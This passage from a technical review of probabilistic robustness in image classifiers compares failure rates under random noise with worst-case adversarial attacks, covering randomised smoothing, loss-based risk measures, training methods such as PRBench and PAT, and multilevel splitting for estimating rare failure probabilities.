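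The theorem is useful only when m is fairly large. For a CIFAR-10 image at 80% confidence, the radius R has to be about 80 times the distance to the boundary when m = 250. For a single random direction, R has to be about 17 million times that distance, and even then the upper limit on the length is 176 times the lower limit.

Their measurements, on 1,000 images for each of four networks, are more informative. They divided the perturbation length found in the subspace by the length the flat formula predicts. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with a quarter to a hundredth of the dimensions. The ratio varied more from image to image in the smaller subspaces, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34. The networks dated from 2016 or earlier, and the comparison did not include single random directions.

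The shorter distance comes from searching within the subspace. Random noise confined to a random subspace crosses a flat boundary about as often as noise of the same length in all directions.

Noise can cause more errors when it is restricted to a subspace chosen to match the data. Ford and colleagues restricted noise to the 100 directions in which MNIST digits vary most. A standard network's accuracy was 63.3% under this noise, compared with 96.9% under ordinary Gaussian noise with the same nominal standard deviation. If the boundary were flat, removing the noise in all other directions could not by itself cause more failures, because it cannot enlarge the noise component that points towards the boundary. So either the boundary is far from flat at this distance, or the restricted noise was stronger in the directions that remained.

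### Errors near noisy images

One result holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns any set of errors that Gaussian noise around x hits with probability p. It states that the share of noisy images within distance r of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/s).

If p is below one half, at least half of the noisy images therefore lie within −s Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. The same expression gives the distance to a flat boundary, which is the shape that keeps errors as far from the noisy images as possible. With p = 1% and s = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

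The inequality limits the distance to an error from the noisy images, not from the original. Suppose a network is right on every image within 5.71 of x and wrong on every image farther away. For a CIFAR-10 picture and s = 0.1, the noise is longer than 5.71 on about 1% of draws, so the failure probability is about 1%. Half of the noisy images lie within about 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires, yet the original has no error within 5.71. A failure probability alone therefore isn't enough to show that the original has a nearby error. We also need evidence about the shape of the boundary, such as the measurements by Ford and colleagues.

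The isoperimetric inequality limits the median distance from noisy images to the nearest error, given how often a network fails under noise. One experiment estimated this distance for five networks by searching for the nearest error to each of 1,000 noisy copies of every test image. The median distances were close to the largest that the inequality allows for the measured failure probability. When a network is near this limit, the distance can only increase if the network fails less often under noise.

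### Do the data make nearby errors unavoidable?

The inequality is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to put almost all of their probability close to any set that isn't very small. Some researchers have proposed that natural images are concentrated in this way. If they were, and a classifier was wrong on, say, 1% of unperturbed images, nearly every other image would be close to one it gets wrong, however it was trained.

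Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether concentration alone explains nearby errors on standard image collections. They looked for a set that contains a given share of the images but has few others nearby. A classifier that was wrong only on such a set would be robust for most images. In most of the settings they tried, the best set they found allowed much more robustness than the best networks had achieved, so they concluded that concentration is not the only reason for nearby errors.

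Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among sets of errors with a flat boundary and found better ones. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255 per value, they raised the worst-case accuracy that concentration allows from about 82% to above 93%. This is strong evidence against concentration of the images as the main cause of nearby errors. The result does not show that a network could learn the required boundary, because both methods only look for a suitable set of errors.

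None of this conflicts with the isoperimetric inequality, because the inequality applies to noise around a single image, and that noise is Gaussian by construction. It does weaken any explanation that relies on natural images being concentrated. In the half-ball model of Sutton and colleagues, for example, most images lie close to the boundary because the classes are concentrated there. Their limit for a single image near a flat boundary is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how images are distributed. That limit explains why random noise misses a nearby error, but not why the network's boundary is so close to the image.

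### When one quantity bounds the other

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set causes a failure, but Gaussian noise usually falls outside that set because it is far longer than the certified radius. For example, if a certificate covers all changes of length up to 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 picture and the noise has s = 0.1, the probability of drawing noise that short is below 10^−2,000. A network with this certificate could therefore still fail on almost every noisy copy of the picture.

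If the boundary is known to be flat, the same radius gives a failure probability of at most Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. The bound is this low almost entirely because of the flatness assumption. Without that assumption, the certified radius would have to reach 5.71 to guarantee a failure probability of about 1%.

Randomised smoothing works in the opposite direction and turns a failure probability into a certified radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It builds a second classifier, g, from the network f. To label an image, g applies f to many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. If f is wrong on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and p is below one half, then g is right on every image within

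−s Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. To see why, move the image by a distance a. The noise moves with it, and f's failure probability may rise. Among all failure regions that start with probability p, a region behind a flat boundary directly ahead gains the most, and its probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + a/s). As long as this is below one half, f gives the right label to most of the noisy copies, so g returns it.

With p = 1% and s = 0.1, the radius is 0.23, so g has no errors within 0.23 of x. In the flat-boundary example, 0.23 is the distance at which f has an error. The certificate does not apply to f, which may fail on an image right next to x.

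Using g requires many runs of the network for each image. Because p has to be estimated from random draws, the certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes f wrong more often. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and tested them at the same noise level. Accuracy was 90.4% at s = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25.

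Sutton and colleagues criticise methods of this kind because the number of samples needed to find even one failing draw near a vulnerable image can grow exponentially with n. This is a sound objection to using random noise of fixed length to find the nearest error of f, but it doesn't undermine the certificate for g, which relies on failures being rare and doesn't require finding one.

### From uniform noise to the attack direction

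The success of a gradient search doesn't show whether it found a large failure region or a tiny one. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures this by drawing random perturbations that lean towards the failing change. If v is the direction of that change, he draws

ξ = κv + standard Gaussian noise

and rescales ξ to the size of the original change. With κ = 0, the result is noise with no preferred direction, which he calls uniform noise. As κ grows, the perturbations gather around v. The share that the network misclassifies is the directional risk.

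Rossolini tested six searches on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with four networks, and also ran tests on CIFAR-10. FGSM takes a single gradient step and PGD takes several. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones. PGN adds noise and favours regions where the loss is smooth. His own method, DN, averages gradients over noisy perturbations around the current direction. As a reference point he uses κ equal to the fourth root of the number of values in the image, which is about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. The results for a ResNet-50, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, were:

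| Search | Success rate | Average risk at the reference κ | κ at which average risk reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
| PGN | 100% | 8.0% | 52 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 11.8% | 37 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

FGSM had the lowest success rate of the searches, but the directions it found had more than four times the risk of those from 20-step PGD. PGD's directions also had the lowest risk on the other three networks. DN's directions had the highest risk, but this is less informative because Rossolini designed DN to find directions with a high risk under this measure.

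The success rates of gradient searches were a poor guide to how many images failed under uniform noise. For a ResNet-50, Rossolini also drew up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted a failure if any of them caused an error. Even so, far fewer images failed than under the gradient searches, and the rates became comparable only when the perturbations were large. For DN, he also ranked the images by directional risk and by risk under uniform noise. The rankings agreed closely at κ = 2 and less well at κ = 10, and the agreement kept falling as κ grew.

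Rossolini treats the reference κ as still close to uniform noise because the perturbations are nearly at right angles to v. But at a flat boundary, failure depends on the component along v, which the reference κ shifts by about 19 standard deviations on ImageNet. Uniform noise would practically never produce such a shift, so the 17.8% for DN does not estimate the failure probability under uniform noise, which could be many orders of magnitude lower. On CIFAR-10 the shift is about seven standard deviations, which still has a probability of less than one in a billion under uniform noise.

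The results at κ = 5 are closer to uniform noise. There, the high-risk pictures were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence. Those it had classified with high confidence had a risk near zero, even though a gradient search could still make many of them fail. A flat boundary would produce much the same pattern if low confidence means that the boundary is close.

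## Measures between the average and the worst case

Researchers have proposed several measures that lie between the failure probability and the worst-case indicator, some for comparing networks and others mainly as training objectives.

Most of these measures use the loss instead of a count of failures. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −ln r, where r is the probability that the network assigns to the right label. The loss is zero when r is 1. When the network is wrong, another label has a probability at least as high, so r is at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. With only two labels, a loss above ln 2 also always means that the network is wrong.

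### Ten perturbations and their losses

Take an image with two possible labels and ten equally likely perturbations, which give the losses

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 2.0 and 6.0.

The network fails on the last two, so the failure probability is 20%. Let L be the loss on a randomly drawn perturbation, and let E stand for the average over draws. The measures are:

- Mean loss: E[L].
- Tolerance: the network passes if its failure probability is at most a chosen share ρ.
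- Loss threshold: the smallest number u that L exceeds with probability at most ρ.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): the mean loss over the worst share α of the perturbations.
- q-norm: (E[L^q])^(1/q), with q at least 1.
- Soft maximum: (1/t) ln E[exp(tL)], with t above 0.
- Maximum: the largest loss in the perturbation set.

Robey and colleagues proposed the tolerance and the loss threshold as a framework for training. They credit the q-norm to Rice and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021. The second column of results below gives the values when the largest loss is 16.0 instead of 6.0.

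| Measure | Largest loss 6.0 | Largest loss 16.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Failure probability | 20% | 20% |
| Loss threshold, ρ = 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss threshold, ρ = 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Soft maximum, t = 1 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 16.0 |

The network passes at a tolerance of 20% and fails at 10%. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) define nearly the same test in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, but they require the failing share to be strictly below the tolerance, so this network would fail their test at 20%.

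CVaR equals the mean loss when α is 100% and approaches the maximum as α shrinks. The q-norm equals the mean at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. The soft maximum goes from the mean to the maximum as t goes from zero to infinity. This maximum excludes perturbations with zero probability. The loss threshold also reaches it, at ρ = 0, but no value of ρ gives the mean in general. At ρ = 50% the threshold is the median, which is 0.2 here, while the mean is 1.0.

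Setting ρ = 50% gives the median loss, which can differ from the mean loss even when the perturbation distribution is symmetric. For example, if a shift is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is its square, the mean loss is 1/3 and the median is 1/4. This contradicts Robey and colleagues' claim that ρ = 50% recovers the mean whenever the perturbation distribution is symmetric.

### Which measures notice severe failures

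Raising the largest loss from 6.0 to 16.0 does not change the failure probability or either loss threshold, but it increases every other measure in the table. A tolerance therefore limits how often the network fails, but not how large the loss is when it does.

"Badly" here refers only to the network's confidence. A loss of 6.0 means the network assigned the right label a probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 16.0 means about one in nine million. The difference matters if a later part of the system relies on the confidence, but the loss does not measure the harm that a wrong label would cause.

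Testers can account for harm in two simple ways. Huang and colleagues let the tester specify a set of acceptable labels, so that calling a car a truck need not count as a failure if the vehicle using the classifier would avoid either one. Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by a weight for each class. In one experiment, they gave handwritten eights a weight of 100 and all other digits a weight of 1. Under Gaussian noise, a network trained on clean digits had a weighted loss several orders of magnitude higher than that of a network trained on noisy digits. The noise-trained network's final loss on noisy test digits was even lower than the other network's on clean ones.

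If the loss is simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, no measure can register severity, and all of them depend only on the failure probability p:

- mean loss = p
- CVaR = p/α, or 1 if p exceeds α
- q-norm = p^(1/q)
- maximum = 1 if p is above zero (again ignoring failures with zero probability)

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) uses the formula given here for CVaR as part of a wider family of losses that depend on p. For any p above zero, the formula's value rises to 1 as α shrinks.

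The q-norm is harder to interpret. A value of 0.5 can mean a failure probability of 25% with q = 2, or about 0.1% with q = 10. Robey and colleagues object to both the q-norm and the soft maximum because, unlike a tolerance of 1%, neither q nor t specifies how much failure is acceptable.

The tolerance measure is the share of test images whose failure probability is at most ρ. It shows whether failures are concentrated in a few images. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues tested in PRBench failed on 2.4% of random perturbations of the images it had originally classified correctly. About 90% of those images had a failure probability of 1% or less, and 5% had one above 10%. The most fragile 5% of images therefore accounted for at least 47% of all failures, and possibly far more.

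### From measure to training objective

Checking a tolerance exactly is very hard. Huang and colleagues prove that it is as hard as deciding whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula, so they use random sampling and limit the chance of a wrong verdict. They also argue that the worst-case test is often uninformative, citing a well-trained ImageNet network for which more than 90% of the images lie within 2/255 per pixel value of an image it gets wrong.

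A tolerance is also unsuitable for gradient training because a small change to the network usually leaves the number of failing draws unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Robey and colleagues therefore train on CVaR, which changes with every loss in the worst share. CVaR is never below the loss threshold for the same share. If the CVaR of the worst 1% is below 0.69, the failure probability is below 1%, because otherwise every loss in that worst 1% would be at least 0.69.

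The q-norm is hard to estimate from a few draws when q is large. In the ten-perturbation example, the perturbation with the largest loss contributes more than 99.99% of E[L^10]. Five random draws miss it 59% of the time, and the estimated q-norm is then at most 2.0, while the true value is 4.8.

### Why averaged risk generalises better

Wang and colleagues' statistically robust risk is the mean loss over both images and perturbations. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this is the mean failure probability. They estimate it with one random perturbation per image, because the errors for individual images mostly cancel over a large collection. Training on this risk is random augmentation, meaning training on randomly perturbed images, and takes no more computation than standard training.

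A network generalises well if it does nearly as well on new images as on its training images. Random noise doesn't depend on the network, so noisy images can be treated as training images from a noisier source, and the usual theory applies. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test loss under random noise has an upper bound that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the network's largest layer, as the bound without noise does.

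The worst perturbation of each image does depend on the network, so every change to the network can move it, which gives training more ways to fit its particular training images. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that the complexity of the worst-case loss grows at least with the square root of the number of input values. High complexity allows a large gap between training and test results but doesn't guarantee one, so, as they acknowledge, the theory only suggests that worst-case robustness generalises worse.

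Their measurements support it more directly. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against worst-case changes of up to about 8/255 per value and tested it in three ways:

| Test of the same network | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 96.3% | 88.1% | 8.2 points |
| Random noise, about three times the attack limit | 94.9% | 86.1% | 8.8 points |
| Gradient search | 67.3% | 40.1% | 27.2 points |

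Since the network is the same in every row, the choice of measure accounts for the difference.

PRBench shows the same pattern. For a network with this kind of training, the gap between training and test images was 25.0 points under gradient search and 11.4 under random noise. The second gap presumably counts all images, in which case much of it is the ordinary loss of accuracy on new images. It cannot come from the published robustness scores, which cover only correctly classified images, because the test score was 99.63% and adding 11.4 points would put the training score above 100%.

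### Does improving one improve the other?

As the three-image example showed, better worst-case accuracy need not mean a lower mean failure probability, so the question is empirical.

PRBench compares 13 training methods across 229 trained networks, seven datasets and ten network designs. Its adversarial training methods search for a harmful perturbation of each image and train on the result. The basic version uses PGD, the multi-step gradient search. KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, whatever the true label. The other main group trains on images with random noise, either directly or through CVaR.

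The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel value by at most 3% or 12% of the brightness range. The published noise results exclude images that the network misclassified without noise, so the columns for all images show those results multiplied by the accuracy without noise, as before.

| Training | Unperturbed | AutoAttack | 3% noise, published | 3% noise, all images | 12% noise, published | 12% noise, all images |
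|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 88.7% | 68.3% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 87.2% | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 95.5% | 82.4% |

In the published results, adversarial training does best under both random noise and attack, but it lowers unperturbed accuracy by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method. Training on uniform noise lowers unperturbed accuracy by less than one point but leaves worst-case accuracy at zero. CVaR training kept 33.5% accuracy against a 20-step PGD search but 0% against AutoAttack, so PGD had missed many failures.

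Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free" and suggest there may be little practical need for methods aimed at failure probability. For 3% noise, this conclusion depends on excluding misclassified images. Across the whole test set, the noise-trained network classifies 93.3% of draws correctly and the PGD-trained network 83.5%, which is lower than even the standard network. With a tolerance of 1%, about 89% of images pass with noise training and 82% with PGD training. The published scores are in the opposite order, at 94.9% for noise training and 98.0% for PGD training.

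PRBench argues that misclassified images should be excluded because keeping a wrong answer isn't robustness, and it treats Robey and colleagues' inclusion of them as a possible error. It quotes another paper that says such an image should have a robustness of zero. But counting an image as zero lowers the average, while excluding it can raise the score of a network that misclassifies more images. A failure probability for actual use has to include every image the system will receive.

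At 12% noise, adversarial training does better by either measure, partly because the noise training had used only weaker noise. Training on Gaussian noise, which was harsher than uniform noise of the same nominal size, raised the result under 12% uniform noise to about 80% of all images, matching PGD training.

Wang and colleagues' results, which count all images, fit this explanation. When the training noise matched the test noise, noise training beat PGD training by about four points at both strengths they tested. When the test noise was about three times the training noise, PGD training scored 86.1% and noise training 76.0%. Adversarial training therefore seems most useful against random noise when the noise may be stronger than expected, while matched noise training is better when the noise strength is known and nobody is attacking.

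### Adversarial training for a lower failure probability

Yi Zhang and colleagues proposed AT-PR in 2025 to improve both quantities. Ordinary adversarial training uses the perturbation with the highest loss. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and picks the failing picture with the largest ball around it in which every picture fails. Zhao describes this as looking for the widest peak in the loss instead of the tallest. Training on the chosen picture should also remove the errors around it.

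However, a wide ball can still have a very low probability. For an image with 3,072 values, a failing ball with half the radius of the perturbation set takes up about 10^−925 of the set's volume. Uniform noise would never land in it in practice, so correcting the model's errors in that ball alone would not noticeably lower the failure probability. The method can help only if training also moves the decision boundary over a much larger region.

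In PRBench, AT-PR had 2.5 points higher unperturbed accuracy than PGD training and did slightly better under random noise, but its worst-case accuracy was 2.3 points lower. KL-PGD achieved much the same balance and took 27 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 160 for AT-PR. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) later reported lower unperturbed accuracy for AT-PR than for PGD training, 80.3% against 82.0%, so AT-PR's advantage in unperturbed accuracy may depend on the training setup.

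PAT starts from a simple upper bound. Every error has a loss of at least 0.69, so the failure probability can't exceed the mean loss divided by 0.69. In the ten-perturbation example this gives 1.0/0.69, which is above 1 and therefore useless. Proving a failure probability below 1% this way would require a mean loss below 0.007.

PAT trains on perturbed images drawn from a distribution that favours high loss and small distance from the original. If the sampling were exact, training would minimise a soft maximum with t of about 0.42, averaged over images with less weight on the more vulnerable ones. For the ten losses above, that soft maximum is 2.05, between the mean of 1.0 and the maximum of 6.0.

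PAT's sampling is far from exact. At each step, PAT adds random noise to the image and then moves it along the gradient with a step size of 0.3. Under standard theory, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 0.77 per step, but the experiments used 0.001. In practice, PAT is therefore close to an ordinary gradient search with a penalty on distance.

The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a WRN-50-2, a wider network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were:

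| Pictures and training | Unperturbed | 20-step PGD | Random noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PAT | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 49.6% | 24.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PAT | 50.0% | 17.3% | 67.1% |

PAT improved the result under random noise and lowered worst-case accuracy in both cases, with almost no change in unperturbed accuracy. But the two tests cover different perturbations. The gradient search could change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, while the noise had a scale of 0.2. PGD training used the same 8/255 limit, whereas PAT had no fixed limit, so PAT may simply have prepared the network for larger changes.

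Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to weights that reduce the influence of images with a very high loss. Removing the weights lowered the CIFAR-100 result from 67.1% to 64.0%, but made no difference for a smaller network on the same images. An image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain a drop of three percentage points, and they report no measure of variation between training runs.

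### Natural corruptions and rare failures

PRBench's main comparisons use uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, and PAT's tests also use pixel noise, so these results don't show how the methods rank under rotation, fog or blur. The ranking could well change, since Engstrom and colleagues found that training against worst-case pixel noise slightly lowered accuracy under random shifts and rotations. The study of colorectal tissue images later applied the PRBench protocol to motion blur, but only in that one medical setting.

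PRBench's main results and the PAT experiments also leave out very small failure probabilities. The strictest tolerance in PRBench's main results is 1%. The PAT experiments drew 100 perturbations per image, so the smallest nonzero failure probability they could record for a single image was also 1%. Averages over thousands of images are much more precise, but the most fragile images dominate them, so they don't show whether a typical robust image fails once in a thousand perturbations or once in a million.

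## Estimating small failure probabilities: plain sampling and multilevel splitting

Measuring a failure probability of one in a million for a single image takes far more than the 100 perturbations per image used in the PAT experiments. Testers can draw many more perturbations, or use a method that shifts the draws towards failures and corrects the estimate for this shift.

### The cost of plain sampling

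Plain sampling draws n independent perturbations of an image, runs the network on each and takes the share of failures as the estimate of p. The number of failures has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). The relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore

√((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small.

The precision depends on np, the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 100/p draws. That is 10,000 draws for a failure probability of 1%, and 100 million for one in a million.

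About one estimate in three will still be off by more than 10%. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter requirement, which limits the probability that the estimate misses p by more than a chosen fraction. For a 10% margin and a 5% chance of missing it, the paper's general bound shows that 2,000/p draws are enough. The usual normal approximation gives about 400/p. The number of draws is proportional to 1/p in every case.

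Plain sampling is slow on large networks. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for five million draws on a DenseNet, an image classifier with roughly two million parameters. At that speed, estimating a failure probability of one in a million with 10% precision would take 20 hours, and one in a billion would take more than two years. Newer hardware is faster, but estimating a probability ten times smaller still takes ten times as long.

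An average over many images is much cheaper to estimate. If a tester picks m images at random and draws k perturbations of each, the squared standard error of the mean failure probability is

(V + W/k)/m,

where V is the variance of p(x) between images and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)). Drawing more perturbations per image reduces only the W term, whereas adding images reduces both. For a fixed number of network runs, one perturbation per image is therefore the best choice as long as there are enough labelled images. This is how Wang and colleagues estimate their averaged risk. With 10,000 images and a mean failure probability of 2.4%, as for the standard CIFAR-10 network in PRBench, one draw per image gives about 240 failures and a relative error of 6.4%.

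In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) note that fragile images keep the average failure probability over a set of images large enough to estimate by plain sampling, but that the failure probability of a single robust image can be many orders of magnitude smaller.

### How multilevel splitting works

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, it can divide a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each of which one sample in ten survives, rather than waiting for the event to occur directly. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the idea in 1951, in work on particle transmission. Webb and colleagues applied an adaptive version to neural networks.

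The method needs a score function, a number that rises as the network nears a failure and reaches zero when it fails. Before it picks a label, a classifier computes a raw score z for every label and chooses the highest. If c is the label of the unperturbed image, the score function for a perturbed image x′ is

s(x′) = the largest value of zᵢ(x′) − z꜀(x′) over all labels i other than c.

If "cat" is the original label with a raw score of 9, and "dog" is second with 6, then s = 6 − 9 = −3. When the two scores are equal, s is zero. The sign of s shows whether the answer has changed, which is the same as an error if the network classified the original image correctly.

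Now take a series of rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which is zero. A perturbation that reaches zero has also reached every lower level, so

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If the levels are close enough together, a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate each factor. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N perturbed images from the perturbation distribution.
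2. Compute their scores and set the next level so that a fixed share ρ of the samples, such as the top 10%, reaches it. If that level would be above zero, use zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of samples that reached the level.
4. Discard the samples below the level and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N samples again.
5. Change every sample with M small random moves that keep it at or above the level. Stop if the level is zero, and otherwise return to step 2.

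The moves are necessary because copying creates no new images. With 10,000 samples, 10% kept at each level and no moves, only 1,000 different images would remain after the first level, 100 after the second and one after the fourth. No score could exceed the highest among the original samples.

Webb and colleagues use Metropolis–Hastings moves, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. Here, that is the perturbation distribution restricted to images that score at or above the current level. Each move proposes a small random change to an image and then accepts or rejects it. For uniform noise and a symmetric random step, the new image is accepted if it lies in the perturbation set and scores at or above the current level. Otherwise, the old image is kept. A sample that follows the restricted distribution still follows it after a move, and after many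 moves it depends little on the image it started from.

Very small steps hardly change the image, while large ones usually take it below the level and are rejected. The program therefore adjusts the step size for each sample to accept about 23% of proposals. After each round of M moves, it halves the step size if the acceptance rate was below this target and increases it by 2% if the rate was above.

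If the network has no failures, the levels approach the highest score in the perturbation set but never reach zero, and the basic algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore made the program stop once the running estimate, which can only fall, drops below a chosen minimum. The program then returns zero, which does not prove that no failure exists.

### A run with six full levels

Suppose ρ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the settings Webb and colleagues used in their first experiment. The scores in this example are invented.

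| Level | Score at the level | Share that reaches it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.1 | 0.1 | 10^−1 |
| 2 | −6.4 | 0.1 | 10^−2 |
| 3 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 10^−3 |
| 4 | −3.5 | 0.1 | 10^−4 |
| 5 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 10^−5 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 10^−6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10^−7 |

At the seventh level, 37% of the samples fail, so the top 10% lie above zero and the program sets the level to zero. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.37, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁷.

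In the ideal case, where the moves produce N independent samples at every level, each factor has the relative error of plain sampling. For small errors, the squared relative errors of the factors add up to that of the product:

6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) + 0.63/(0.37 × 10,000) = 0.0056.

The square root gives a relative error of about 7.5%. In the adaptive version, the share is fixed and the position of the level is random, but with many samples the error is about the same.

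Each level takes N × M = 10 million runs of the network, so seven levels take about 70 million. The total includes a last round of moves after the final level, which produces a varied collection of failing images that developers can inspect or use for training. For the same precision, plain sampling would need about 1/(3.7 × 10^−7 × 0.0056), or 500 million runs, about seven times as many as splitting.

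Splitting saves much more for rarer failures. At p = 10^−12, it takes twelve levels and 120 million runs, with an ideal relative error of 10.4%. Plain sampling would need about 9 × 10^13 runs to match that, nearly 800,000 times as many. On the DenseNet, at five million runs an hour, splitting would take one day and plain sampling about 2,100 years.

For more common failures, splitting needs more runs than plain sampling. At p = 0.001, it takes 30 million runs to reach a precision that plain sampling reaches with about 370,000. With these settings, the two methods need the same number of runs for the same precision when the failure probability is roughly four in a million. Using fewer moves would raise that probability, provided the samples still became nearly independent.

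Raising the quantile ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the number of levels needed to reach a probability of 10^−12 from 12 to 40, and lowers the ideal relative error from 10.4% to 6.3%. But Webb and colleagues found that high values of ρ biased the estimates in practice, so they settled on 0.1. The bias probably arises because real moves leave some dependence between samples, and the resulting errors build up over more levels.

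### Tests against plain sampling

The first experiment used a six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles' paths will collide. The network is small enough for exact verification, so researchers already knew which of 500 stated properties it could violate (172) and which it always satisfied (328).

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling that used 10 billion draws per property. Both methods correctly returned zero for all 328 properties without violations. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that the network could violate, while plain sampling returned zero for eight of them. With that many draws, the chance of seeing no violation is 37% if the violation probability is one in 10 billion, and about 5% if it is three times as high. The eight missed properties therefore probably had violation probabilities of a few in 10 billion or less.

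For the more common violations, the two methods agreed closely, which is good evidence that splitting had little bias there. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling, but the two methods were not run to the same precision. For a violation probability of 1%, 10 billion draws give a relative error of 0.01%, which is far smaller than needed, so plain sampling could have stopped much earlier.

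Varying the number of samples per level from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference. More moves made little difference when ρ was 0.1 but gave clearly better estimates when ρ was 0.25 or 0.5.

Images have many more inputs, so it takes more moves to turn a copy into a fresh sample. Webb and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using uniform noise of various strengths. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values and needed more moves, up to 2,000, for comparable accuracy. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for plain sampling with five billion draws.

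On CIFAR-100, they tested the DenseNet with up to 2,000 moves but only 300 samples, the most that fitted into memory. A splitting run took five to fifteen minutes, and the results agreed with plain sampling where that was feasible. But five million plain draws can measure a probability to within 10% only if it is above about two in 100,000. For rarer failures, the main evidence is that the estimates stabilized as the number of moves grew.

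Small samples also limit the precision. With 300 samples and ρ = 0.1, the ideal relative error for a failure probability of one in a million is 42%. Webb and colleagues plotted their results on a logarithmic scale that covers many orders of magnitude, where such an error hardly shows. Estimates with this error can distinguish 10^−6 from 10^−9, but they can't show that one network fails 20% less often than another.

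In their last experiment, Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network through 100 rounds of training meant to produce certificates against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. They estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images under uniform noise with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Most of the images were robust at 0.1 before this training began. At 0.2, the failure probabilities fell as training went on. At 0.3, they began to rise again after about 20 rounds, so further training made the network more vulnerable to random changes of that size.

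Webb and colleagues used certificates and splitting to bound the share of images without failures. The share of images certified is a lower bound. The share for which splitting returns zero is an upper bound, because splitting returns zero for every image without failures and perhaps for some others. They set the stopping threshold for splitting at e^−250, or about 3 × 10^−109. They could not compute certificates at 0.2 or 0.3, or at 0.1 for the first 31 rounds, because doing so needed too much memory.

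### Replacing one sample at a time

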